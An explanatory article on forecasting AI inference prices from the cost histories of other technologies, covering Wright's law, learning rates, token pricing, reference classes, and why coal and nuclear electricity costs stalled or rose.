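# Forecasting AI inference prices from the cost histories of other technologies

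## Cost curves, learning rates and the price of AI inference

Technology cost forecasting means estimating a technology's future cost from its past costs. It began with aircraft in the 1920s and 1930s, and engineers and economists have since applied it to chemicals, computer memory, wind turbines, solar panels and dozens of other products. Inference, which means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output, is a recent candidate for this kind of forecasting. Companies sell inference by the unit and publish their prices, so it has a short price history. People who build on AI, invest in it or regulate it want to know how those prices will change.

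Forecasts of this kind mostly use two formulas. Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total quantity produced so far, and the generalised Moore's law relates it to time. Both are simple enough to fit to a dozen data points. Deciding what to measure as the "cost" is harder, especially for AI.

### Unit cost, price and cumulative production

Unit cost is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a technology's output, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity or a tonne of ammonia. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used it to measure progress because it applies to very different technologies. They conceded that the unit can change, since a transistor inside a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component that preceded it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) give television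 sets as an unfavourable case for this measure because their quality rose dramatically over the years in the data.

Cost is what the producer spends, and price is what the buyer pays. Forecasters usually want cost data, because technical progress affects cost directly, but they usually have to use prices instead. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) write in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that they would prefer unit costs in principle but that these are often unavailable. Using prices introduces no bias while the seller's margin stays a constant share of the price, because cost and price then fall by the same percentage. When the two change at different rates, prices give a biased estimate of the cost trend.

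Alberth, in *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, relays an explanation of how prices diverge from costs from the Boston Consulting Group, which popularised these curves in the 1960s. Early in a product's life, the producer's costs fall but the savings often do not reach the buyer. Later, competition brings a "shake-up" and the price catches up with the fall in costs. Someone who fitted a trend to the shake-up years alone would mistake a shrinking margin for technical progress and extrapolate a fall that has to end once the margin is gone.

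Cumulative production, the total number of units made up to a given date, is used as a measure of experience. Records seldom go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing production by assuming that production had always grown at the rate seen in the data. Under that assumption, production before the first recorded year equals that year's output divided by the growth rate. If 100 units were made in the first recorded year, the missing production is 1,000 units at 10 per cent growth and 5,000 at 2 per cent. The correction is large for a slow-growing product such as milk, and it considerably raises the estimated effect of experience on cost.

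### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding study in 1936. Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967) dates the start of the work to 1922. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, Wright plotted the cost of an aircraft, or one component of that cost, against the aircraft's sequence number in production. The result was a falling curve that flattened out on ordinary axes and a straight line on logarithmic axes. The data were limited, with one series ending before the 150th aircraft and another before the 40th.

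Wright attributed the fall to more proficient workers, fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more units, and tooling that let less skilled workers do the job. Mishina points out that these reasons match Adam Smith's explanation of the division of labour almost exactly, so they are as much about scale as about learning. Wright seems to have been aware of the ambiguity. The result became known as a learning curve, but according to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright was careful not to describe it that way.

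Wright's original version concerned the average labour cost of all the aircraft built so far, which is a different thing from the cost of the latest one. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, from the cost guide of the US Government Accountability Office, has a simple example: if the first 10 units cost $100 each on average and the average falls by 10 per cent per doubling, the first 20 units cost $90 each on average. Units 11 to 20 must then have cost $80 each, so the newest units are cheaper than the headline average suggests. J. R. Crawford, working with aircraft data from the Second World War, applied the constant percentage to the individual unit instead, and the modern formula takes that form too. In the notation of Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, with a constant added for the starting level, it is

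c = a·x^(−α)

where c is the unit cost, x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and α (alpha) measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), a figure known as the progress ratio. The learning rate is the percentage saved per doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−α)

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, each doubling of cumulative production reduces unit cost to 80 per cent of its previous level, so 2^(−α) = 0.8 and α is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times its starting level and unit cost is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of where it began. Because cost in this model depends only on cumulative production, that fall takes ten years if cumulative production doubles every year and fifty if it doubles every five years. The costs of mature products seem to stop falling for the same reason, since a factory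 that has made a billion units must make another billion to cut its unit cost by a further 20 per cent.

Way and colleagues cite a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5 and 40 per cent, or α between roughly 0.07 and 0.7, while minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an α near zero. For a current example, *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that launch cost per kilogram fell 0.34 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the cumulative payload sent to space. That is an α of 0.34, or a learning rate of about 21 per cent, close to the 20 per cent case.

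A learning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cost it describes. Mishina studied the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built in Seattle during the war. A simple regression gives a 27.9 per cent fall in direct labour hours per doubling of cumulative output, and the hours per airframe fell by 89 per cent, from 142,837 in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. The price the US government paid fell by only 40 per cent between the first and last aircraft of the main production series, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials made up most of the cost, and the later bombers were also better machines. Some writers use "learning curve" only for a single production process and "experience curve" for the total cost of a product category, which also reflects new designs and changes in market structure. Any curve drawn through AI prices is an experience curve in that sense.

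### The generalised Moore's law

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Farmer and Lafond study a generalised version, in which the unit cost of any technology changes by a constant percentage per year, whatever producers make:

c = c0·e^(−μt)

Here c0 is the initial cost, t is the time in years, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718) and μ (mu) is the rate of decline. Farmer and Lafond omit the minus sign from the formula, so in their tables an improving technology has a negative μ. Their μ is the log rate, the annual change in the natural logarithm of the cost, and it equals −μ as written here.

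People quote the same rate of decline in at least three ways: as a continuous annual rate μ, as an annual percentage fall, or as "N times cheaper per year". Confusing them can make a forecast badly wrong. The annual percentage fall is 1 − e^(−μ), or equivalently 1 − 1/N, where N = e^μ and μ = ln N.

| Log rate | Annual fall | Times cheaper per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
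| −0.05 | 5% | 1.05 | 14 years |
| −0.10 | 10% | 1.1 | 7 years |
| −0.51 | 40% | 1.7 | 16 months |
| −0.69 | 50% | 2 | 12 months |
| −1.10 | 67% | 3 | 8 months |
| −2.30 | 90% | 10 | 4 months |
| −4.61 | 99% | 100 | 2 months |

Percentages make large differences between fast price falls look small. An annual fall of 90 per cent makes something 10 times cheaper, while a fall of 99 per cent makes it 100 times cheaper. Log rates avoid this problem and can be added across years. A 50 per cent fall is a log rate of −0.69, and two years at that rate add up to −1.39, a fall of 75 per cent, whereas adding the percentages would wrongly give 100. Log rates are also easy to annualise. If a price falls tenfold in 18 months, the log rate is −2.30 divided by 1.5, or −1.54 a year, which is an annual fall of 78 per cent, or a factor of 4.6. A related mistake is to treat the percentage growth in quantity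 as the percentage fall in price. Moore's doubling every two years means 41 per cent more transistors per year, but if the chip sells for the same amount, the price of each transistor falls by 29 per cent a year.

Nagy and colleagues note that Moore's law predicts cost from the date and Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production, so using Wright's law to predict the cost in a future year also requires a production forecast. Researchers have tested both laws on past data and found only a small difference in accuracy.

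### Tokens, input prices and output prices

Language models process text in tokens, short pieces of roughly four characters or 0.75 English words (Anthropic, *Pricing*). Sellers quote prices in dollars per million tokens, with one price for input (the text the user supplies) and a higher one for output (the text the model generates). Output costs more because the hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to produce the answer one token at a time (Rijo 2026, *Explaining inference cost*). Among frontier models, the most capable available, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens in November 2026 (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

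A single "price per token" depends on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. If a model's price is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the blended price is $16 per million at a ratio of three to one and $11.20 at nine to one. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different prices for the same model on the same day.

Buyers may also pay more or less than the list price. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input and output. Cached input is text the system has already processed and stored, such as a long document that a user asks about repeatedly, and it is much cheaper. In an example from Anthropic, an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5 costs $0.705, or $0.525 if 40,000 of its 50,000 input tokens come from the cache. The cost falls by about a quarter with no change in listed prices. Anthropic also halves its rates for batches of work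 that can wait and negotiates discounts with large customers. For long prompts, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at twice the normal input rate and 1.5 times the normal output rate.

The cost of a request depends as much on the number of tokens as on the price of each. Many current models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the user pays for it at the output rate. Rijo prices a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer at about $0.009 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same request costs about $0.11, twelve times as much.

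The price of inference can also differ from its cost. Rijo notes that a provider can sell below its serving cost to win market share, or above it to recover what it spent on training. The Boston Consulting Group's account of margins applies here because outsiders rarely see an AI company's cost of serving a token.

### Four things called the price of AI

A token is a stable unit of text, but one from a 2026 model can be worth far more to a user than one from a 2023 model. Researchers therefore compare models released years apart on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let them estimate what a given level of performance costs, which is one of four quantities that people call the price of AI.

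A model's list price is its published rate. The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a set score on a benchmark, so the model that sets it changes whenever a cheaper one reaches that score. The average price paid is buyers' total spending divided by the number of tokens they buy, and it changes when they switch between cheap and expensive models, even if every list price stays the same. The cost of finishing a task with the newest model is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, including those used for reasoning and failed attempts.

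These can move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring input tokens, that the best model in year one costs $20 per million output tokens, and that buyers split their tokens evenly between it and a small model at $2. In year two the old model still costs $20, but a new small model matches its benchmark score for $5. A new flagship also costs $20, but uses 300,000 tokens on a hard task where the old model used 100,000. Buyers use the flagship for 80 per cent of their tokens and the $5 model for the rest.

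| Quantity | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the old model, per million tokens | $20 | $20 | none |
| Price of the old model's benchmark score, per million tokens | $20 | $5 | down 75% |
| Average price paid, per million tokens | $11 | $17 | up 55% |
| Cost of a hard task on the newest model | $2 | $6 | up 200% |

All four rows describe the same market. The quantity in the last row need not rise, since a newer model may also need fewer tokens, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports for demanding tasks. OpenAI had cut the list price, but when Willison tested the release, the same drawing cost more than on the previous model at the maximum effort setting (effort controls how much the model reasons) and less at the setting below.

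Which quantity to forecast depends on who will use the forecast. A company that sorts customer emails and is happy with today's quality should forecast the fixed-performance price. A company that always moves to the best model should forecast the cost per task. An investor estimating sellers' revenue needs the average price paid and the volume sold. The list price of one model matters mostly to a buyer who cannot easily switch.

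### The order of the steps

A forecaster who uses the cost histories of other technologies has to make several choices, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Choose a comparison class: the past technologies whose record will stand in for the future of inference. It has to include those whose costs levelled off or rose, because nobody could have excluded them in advance.
2. Choose the predictor, either time or cumulative production. The second requires a forecast of how many tokens the industry will produce.
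3. Set the error bars from how far the same rule missed when researchers applied it to past data.
4. Pick the price series that matches the question, and keep to it. A trend measured on the fixed-performance price cannot forecast a company's bill for frontier models.
5. Split the price into hardware, software and profit margin where the data allow, since each can fall at its own speed and run out for its own reasons.
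6. Make the forecast, write down in advance which later prices would count against it, and check it when they arrive.

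## How fast unit costs have fallen across technologies

Two or three years of AI prices are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. A comparison class adds the price records of other technologies, over periods long enough to include setbacks. To build one, a forecaster chooses which price series to include, picks a unit of output for each technology, adjusts the prices for inflation and calculates a single rate of change for each series. The choice of series affects the result most, so it is best made before looking at the rates.

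### The Performance Curve Database

Much of the evidence comes from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. Each series gives the cost or price of one unit in each year, usually with the quantity produced. Nagy and colleagues used 62 of these technologies, grouped as chemicals, hardware, energy and other, to compare forecasting rules. They required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production data, and a unit that kept the same function throughout. The longest series covered 39 years. They otherwise used whatever data they could find in research articles, government reports and market research, and they warn that the series almost certainly contain large measurement errors.

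Farmer and Lafond added a few other sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 66 series that each cover between 8 and 79 years. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2025) presents the same 66. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* lists acrylic fibre in 1966 dollars per pound, Japanese beer in 1955 yen, and American cars in gallons of fuel per mile, which measures fuel use, not cost. The different base years don't affect the rates of change, because a constant factor cancels out. Inflation does matter, at least for technologies whose costs fall slowly. Leaving 3 per cent inflation in a price series understates a 6 per cent annual fall by half, but barely affects a 90 per cent annual fall.

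Of the 66 series, 43 are chemicals or metals, 10 are energy technologies and only 4 are hardware. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published that year. Conclusions about "technologies in general" drawn from this list therefore rest mostly on bulk chemicals, and largely on data more than fifty years old.

### Annual rates of decline

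The median log rate in Farmer and Lafond's list is −0.06, a fall in unit cost of about 6 per cent a year. Half of the technologies have rates between −0.08 and −0.02. The list breaks down by industry as follows.

| Industry | Series | Median log rate | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and metals | 43 | −0.06 | Polyester fibre, −0.12 | Magnesium, 0.00 |
| Energy | 10 | about −0.04 | Solar modules, −0.10 | Nuclear electricity, +0.13 |
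| Consumer goods and food | 8 | −0.02 | Cars (fuel use), −0.08 | Gas ranges, −0.01 |
| Hardware | 4 | −0.48 | Hard disk drives, −0.58 | Laser diodes, −0.36 |
| Genomics | 1 | −0.84 | DNA sequencing | |

A price falling at the median rate for chemicals is still at 55 per cent of its starting level after ten years, while one falling at the median rate for hardware is below 1 per cent. No technology on the list has a log rate between polyester fibre's −0.12 and the laser diode's −0.36. Averages can therefore mislead. The mean of all 66 is about −0.09, and nearly half of it comes from five series (the four hardware technologies and DNA sequencing). Counting each of the five industry groups once is defensible, because the 43 chemicals are hardly independent of one another. Doing so leaves the median at −0.06 but moves the mean to −0.29, a rate that no technology on the list has had.

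Nagy and colleagues found roughly exponential improvement in beer and gas pipelines as well as in information technology, though information technology improved faster. They therefore disagree with the first part of Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology had given people the wrong idea.

### Learning rates

Per doubling of production, hardware costs have fallen at rates similar to those of other technologies. Lafond and colleagues fitted Wright's law to 51 technologies. They started with the 53 in Farmer and Lafond's list that had improved by a statistically significant amount, then dropped two with unusable production data. The median exponent α is 0.605, which corresponds to a learning rate (the fall in cost per doubling of production) of 34 per cent. Half of the technologies have learning rates between 23 and 44 per cent. The rate is 47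 per cent for hard disk drives, 44 for transistors, 38 for DRAM (the main type of computer memory) and 17 for laser diodes.

Phenol, an industrial chemical, and the transistor have almost the same exponent, 0.853 and 0.849, but the price of phenol fell by about 7 per cent a year and that of transistors by 39 per cent. Cumulative production of phenol took nearly eight years to double, while that of transistors took about 14 months. In these data, prices fell faster in computing than in chemicals mostly because output grew faster. If AI companies doubled their cumulative output of tokens every year, even the median learning rate would imply a price fall of 34 per cent a year, close to the rate for the hardware group.

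The highest learning rates deserve little trust. Milk's is 83 per cent, but its cumulative production grew by only 0.7 per cent a year. At that rate, production would take about a century to double, and the data cover only 78 years. Milk's learning rate also depends heavily on the correction for missing early production. That correction is one reason the median for all 51 technologies is higher than the learning rates usually reported for energy.

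Researchers have estimated learning rates more often for electricity than for any other field. *The experience curve theory and its application* (Samadi, 2018) reviews 67 studies, extending an earlier review by Rubin and colleagues.

| Technology | Learning rates found |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | mostly 15 to 25% |
| Onshore wind, older global studies | 10 to 19% |
| Onshore wind, global studies with data up to 2008–2014 | 2 to 8% |
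| Offshore wind | 0 to 3% |
| Solar thermal plants | 5 to 16% |
| Biomass plants | 2 to 15% |
| Coal plants | 6 to 12% |
| Natural gas plants | −13 to 25% |
| Nuclear plants | −49 to 22% |

The unit costs of small, mass-produced devices, especially solar panels, have fallen more with each doubling of cumulative production than those of large plants built on site. Samadi attributes this to standardisation, since a factory can repeat the same steps thousands of times, whereas much of the work on a power station depends on its location. AI hardware involves both kinds of production, because the chips come from factories but the data centres and their power supply are built on site.

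Learning rates also vary widely within a single technology. The highest and lowest rates for natural gas come from the same study of combined-cycle plants, which found a learning rate of −13 per cent for 1981 to 1991 and 25 per cent for 1991 to 1997. A forecaster who relied on a single published rate for gas turbines could therefore have got the direction of the cost change wrong. The same researchers put the learning rate for the cost of electricity from those plants at 15 per cent over the whole period, but at only 6 per cent once they removed the effect of cheaper gas.

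*A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry* (Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues, 2025) lists further reasons why estimates for the same technology disagree, including the starting cost, the number of data points, the geographical area and the exchange rate. Differences of a few percentage points in the learning rate matter a great deal over many doublings. According to Samadi, the International Energy Agency estimated in 2000 that solar power would become competitive after 150 gigawatts of installations at a learning rate of 22 per cent, but only after 600 gigawatts at 18 per cent.

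### Technologies missing from the data

A technology enters the database only if it sold for about a decade and somebody recorded its price, so products that failed in their third year are rarely included. People who study learning take little interest in products whose costs stagnated, and Lafond and colleagues say that the database came from experience curves in the literature, not from a representative sample. Their 51 technologies also exclude 13 series that Farmer and Lafond had already set aside because they showed no significant improvement. That exclusion was reasonable for testing a model of improving technologies, but it removes the cases a forecaster needs to estimate how often prices fail to keep falling.

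The "typical" rate depends partly on which series the database includes. Farmer and Lafond mention that they and other colleagues examined more than a hundred minerals and found that none changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Each mineral's annual log rate was therefore within 0.023 of zero. Had the database included those minerals, its median rate would also have been close to zero, though few people would consider minerals a good model for AI.

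The absence of failed technologies from the cost records probably biases forecasts for AI less than forecasts for a technology still in the laboratory, because inference already has a large market and is unlikely to vanish from the record. Selection on recent performance is a bigger problem for forecasts based on other technologies. People ask about AI prices because those prices have recently fallen fast, so the right comparison is with what happened to other technologies after two or three years of very fast cost declines. Full-period averages for successful products do not measure this, and they are likely to overstate future declines for any technology picked for a recent run of luck.

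Missing data from the early years has the opposite effect. Samadi notes that data from a technology's first years are scarce and uncertain, so the typical series describes a product that has already stabilized, unlike AI inference. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, separated the effect of larger plants from that of learning and concluded that a simple learning rate may underestimate cost declines for new power technologies. But costs can also rise in the early years. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues describe work on coal gasification plants that allows for increases during the first few doublings, while engineers solve problems of scale and reliability.

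Patents offer a partial check because they exist for many technologies whose prices nobody tracked. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, divided 97 per cent of US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015 into 1,757 fields. They used how central each field's patents were in the citation network to estimate how fast performance in that field improved. They derived the formula from 30 technologies with measured rates of improvement. Those technologies and others like them cover less than 15 per cent of patents.

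Singh and colleagues put the average improvement rate at 19 per cent a year, but more than 60 per cent of the fields improved by less than 12.5 per cent, and only 11 per cent exceeded their estimate of 36.5 per cent for integrated circuits. The cost data show the same pattern of many slow technologies and a few very fast ones, which makes it less likely that the database is unrepresentative. The similarity doesn't resolve the question of failed technologies, because the 30 technologies behind the formula also lasted long enough for somebody to measure them.

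### Margins and quality

Almost all of the studies in Samadi's review use prices, though ideally they would use costs. The resulting error is smaller in longer series. If competition eliminates a large profit margin and halves a product's price while its cost stays the same, this adds 0.05 a year to the measured log rate over fifteen years, but 0.35 a year over two years, which is as much as the entire rate for laser diodes. The error matters even in long series, since 0.05 is most of the median for chemicals, but a two-year series of AI prices could look like computer hardware without any technical progress. Rising margins have the opposite effect. Before 2009, demand for onshore wind turbines exceeded supply, so manufacturers charged more and the measured learning rate fell. More expensive steel and copper also contributed to the fall.

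Changes in quality cause a more awkward problem. A pound of ammonia was the same product in 1950 and 1970, so its price series needs no correction for quality. Newer wind turbines, however, have taller towers and longer blades, which make them more expensive per unit of capacity but let them generate more electricity in weak winds. Turbine prices reflect the extra cost but not the extra electricity, and Samadi reports that learning rates are generally higher when researchers use the cost of electricity instead.

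Like the turbine price, most series in the database don't account for improvements beyond the chosen unit. The fixed-performance price of AI does, so comparing its fall with Farmer and Lafond's figure for television sets makes AI look more exceptional than it is. The list price per token ignores quality, so it is fairer to compare that with the uncorrected series. Correcting for quality barely matters for chemicals, so the contrast between AI and ammonia remains after any such correction.

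### All technologies, hardware or software

Using all technologies as the reference class requires the least judgement. It avoids selecting only those whose costs fell fast, and it includes some whose costs stagnated or rose. However, there is no obvious reason why the price of running a neural network should follow that of an industrial chemical such as phthalic anhydride, and five of the 66 series show that much faster declines can last for more than a decade.

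Computing hardware is the more direct comparison, because inference runs on chips and uses a great deal of memory. But there are only four hardware series, all for successful technologies from related industries that grew quickly in overlapping decades. Inference is also sold as a service, and its price has to cover power, buildings and staff as well as chips. If these other costs fall more slowly than the cost of chips, a forecast based on the rate for hardware will overstate the fall in inference prices. Farmer and Lafond point out that the cost of solar electricity has fallen more slowly than the price of panels, because a working installation needs much besides panels. Samadi cites evidence that the other costs of solar have fallen about as fast, so the size of that gap is disputed.

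Better software could lower the price faster than hardware improvements alone, because it gets more out of the same chip. The twenty fastest-improving fields in Singh and colleagues' estimates all involve software, with rates between 142 and 229 per cent a year. These figures should not be taken at face value, because there are hardly any long measured series for software and the formula behind the estimates is based almost entirely on other kinds of technology. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces measured rates for 28 fields, including 65 per cent a year for optical data transmission and 50 per cent for wireless transmission, both far below the software estimates. The estimates also use patents that predate today's language models, and they concern performance in general, not the price of a service.

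The choice of technology class affects the forecast more than almost any later refinement. Over five years, a price of $10 per million tokens would fall to $7.40 at the median rate for all technologies and to 93 cents at the median rate for hardware. At the rate for the slowest of the twenty software fields, 142 per cent a year, it would fall to 12 cents if that figure is an ordinary annual percentage, or to less than one cent if it is a log rate, as Singh and colleagues' formula implies.

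Hardware seems the best starting point for forecasting the part of the price that pays for chips, and the full set of 66 technologies is a guide to how slowly costs could fall. The software estimates are too uncertain to supply a rate, but they are a reason to think prices could fall faster than the hardware rate. A forecaster can still use a narrower reference class if the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on how fast its members improved.

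## Why some technologies stopped getting cheaper or became dearer

Some technologies on Farmer and Lafond's list did not get cheaper, and nuclear electricity became much more expensive. A forecaster who knows why can check whether the same causes apply to AI inference.

A plateau is a period when unit cost stops falling, and an escalation is one when it rises for years while producers keep building. A chart of cost against time can show a false plateau if cumulative production is taking longer to double. If cost is plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes instead, it keeps falling along the straight line predicted by Wright's law in a false plateau but levels off in a real one.

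### Coal-fired electricity

McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed the cost of electricity from American coal plants between 1882 and 2006. They calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour as the sum of maintenance, fuel and capital:

cost = operation and maintenance + (coal price + transport) / (energy content × efficiency) + (construction cost × annual repayment rate) / (capacity factor × 8,760 hours)

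Efficiency is the share of the coal's energy that the plant turns into electricity. The capacity factor is the plant's output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. The total cost fell by 90 per cent between 1902 and 1970, from about 30 cents to 3 cents in 2006 dollars, then rose by 57 per cent by 2006.

| Source of the change, cents per kWh | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
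| Efficiency | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| Capacity factor | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Coal transport | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Coal price | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Interest rates | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

More than half of the early fall came from efficiency, which rose from below 3 per cent in the first plants to about 33 per cent around 1960 and then stopped rising. A typical modern design has a theoretical limit of about 46 per cent, and losses in the boiler, turbine and pumps reduce that by nearly a third. The tenfold gain cut the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour by 90 per cent, but a further rise from 33 to 43 per cent would cut it by only 23 per cent.

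The price of coal showed no trend in more than a century. McNerney and colleagues could not reject a random walk, in which each year's price is last year's plus an unpredictable change. They attribute this to trading. If everyone expected the price to rise steadily, speculators would buy coal now and store it, which would raise the price at once. While efficiency was improving, the fuel cost of electricity could fall even if the coal price didn't, because each kilowatt-hour needed less coal. After efficiency stalled, fuel costs rose and fell with the coal price. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the total cost of generation by 64 per cent.

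"Historical costs of coal-fired electricity and implications for the future" concludes that coal prices set a "fluctuating floor" under the future cost of coal-fired electricity. Coal prices do not explain the lasting increase in cost after 1970, however, because coal was slightly cheaper in 2006 than in 1970. Almost 90 per cent of that increase came from construction, whose cost per kilowatt doubled between 1970 and 1987. New laws required plants to limit pollution, but sulphur scrubbers added only about 15 per cent to the cost of a plant, and cooling towers about 6 per cent. Longer construction times, lower productivity in the building industry and a return to smaller plants probably contributed, and part of the increase remains unexplained.

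### The slowest-falling part of a cost

The argument about coal applies to any cost that is a sum of parts. If each part i falls at its own continuous rate μᵢ and makes up a share sᵢ of the total, the total falls at the weighted average of those rates:

μ = s₁μ₁ + s₂μ₂ + …

As the fast-falling parts of a product's cost shrink, the slowest-falling part makes up more of the total, and the total's rate of decline approaches that of the slowest part. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $90 falls by 30 per cent a year and $10 never changes. The total falls by 27 per cent in the first year but by only about 6 per cent in the eleventh.

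| Year | Falling part | Fixed part | Total | Fixed share | Fall in total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $90.00 | $10 | $100.00 | 10% | 27% |
| 5 | $15.13 | $10 | $25.13 | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | $2.54 | $10 | $12.54 | 80% | 6% |
| 15 | $0.43 | $10 | $10.43 | 96% | 1% |

The cost of the improving part kept falling by 30 per cent a year, but by year 15 it was too small for further falls to matter.

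Wright's law with a floor describes the same situation in terms of production:

c = f + a·x^(−α)

The floor f is the part of the cost that experience does not reduce, and a is the rest of the first unit's cost. As cumulative production x grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the unit cost c approaches f.

The floor is very hard to estimate from early data. Suppose the floor is $10, the first unit costs $100, and the other $90 has a learning rate of 20 per cent. After three doublings the unit cost is $56. A forecaster who fitted the ordinary version of Wright's law to those three doublings would get a learning rate of 17.5 per cent, and the fitted curve would match every point to within 1 per cent. But the curve would give $15 after ten doublings, when the true cost is $20, and $2 after twenty, when the true cost is $11. A good fit to a short price history is therefore not evidence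 against a floor. A better way to look for one is to list the inputs and ask what each would still cost if everything else became free.

### Nuclear construction costs

Coal plants became more expensive to build after decades of getting cheaper, and the cost of building nuclear plants rose more. Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the cost of electricity from each of 99 American reactors. They argued that some cost projections for new reactors were so far below the historical medians that they needed special justification. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimates that American construction costs rose 10 to 15 per cent a year above inflation in the decade to 1984, which would make a reactor 2.6 to 4 times as expensive after ten years. In the American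 data that Grubler plots, the most expensive reactor completed in 1989 cost about $13,800 per kilowatt, including interest.

France had much better conditions. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered 58 reactors of one basic type, started from a proven American design and faced stable regulation. Even so, Grubler estimates that construction cost rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984, 10,000 in 1990 and 14,500 for the last four reactors, in 1998 money. The average building time doubled from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four, while running costs stayed flat.

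Grubler had no accounts for individual reactors, so he spread EDF's yearly spending over the reactors under construction. Across 24 sets of assumptions, the cost increase ranged from 3 to 4.2 times. He published the work in a journal in 2010 as *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*.

Grubler blames the rising cost of French reactors mostly on design changes that had little to do with safety. EDF wanted larger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but the building sites became more complex and the work took longer. Equipment makers wanted more French components, and the French atomic energy commission wanted a design of its own. EDF also overestimated demand, then stretched out construction to keep its skilled workforce employed.

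Later research supports the emphasis on design changes but found a smaller cost increase than earlier studies had. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Leveque used construction costs that the French national audit office had published in 2012. They found that larger reactors cost more, but that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same size and type. The American laboratory NLR bases its projection of cheaper reactors on this same effect and on better project management.

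*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) challenged the idea that nuclear power must become more expensive. It covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and in some countries and periods they fell. The paper concluded that the technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Two of its authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank whose *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues more generally that there is little evidence from other fields that people get worse at something the more they do it.

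In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that Lovering and colleagues had chosen their data selectively and included misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors. The 2016 version of the reply also criticises them for using overnight costs, which leave out interest during construction. Overnight costs therefore don't show the added interest when construction takes longer. If a company spends evenly over the construction period and pays 7 per cent interest, the interest adds about 21 per cent to a reactor's overnight cost if it takes 63 months to build and 48 per cent if it takes 126. With the same overnight cost, the slower reactor costs over a fifth more in total.

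The multi-country data count against a universal law of rising costs, because even if the critics are right about interest and selection, not every country's record matches the American one. But how suddenly the trend changed is more useful to a forecaster. Lang (2017) calculated learning rates for seven countries and found that costs fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose rapidly. A forecaster who extrapolated the early trend to 2015 would have predicted about a tenth of nuclear power's actual cost.

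### Why interacting parts slow improvement

People who build reactors need not get worse at their work for progress to stall, because the product itself can be hard to improve. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of this. A product has many components, and a change to one component affects d components, including itself. Improvement happens by trial and error:

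1. An engineer picks a component at random.
2. A change to it gives new, random costs to that component and to those that depend on it.
3. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the engineer keeps the change. Otherwise the engineer discards it.

Improvements become rarer as costs fall, and this happens much faster when components interact. Suppose each change gives a component a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component's cost is already down to 0.1. A change to an independent component lowers its cost one time in ten. If a change affects three components, it lowers their total cost only when the new costs add up to less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220.

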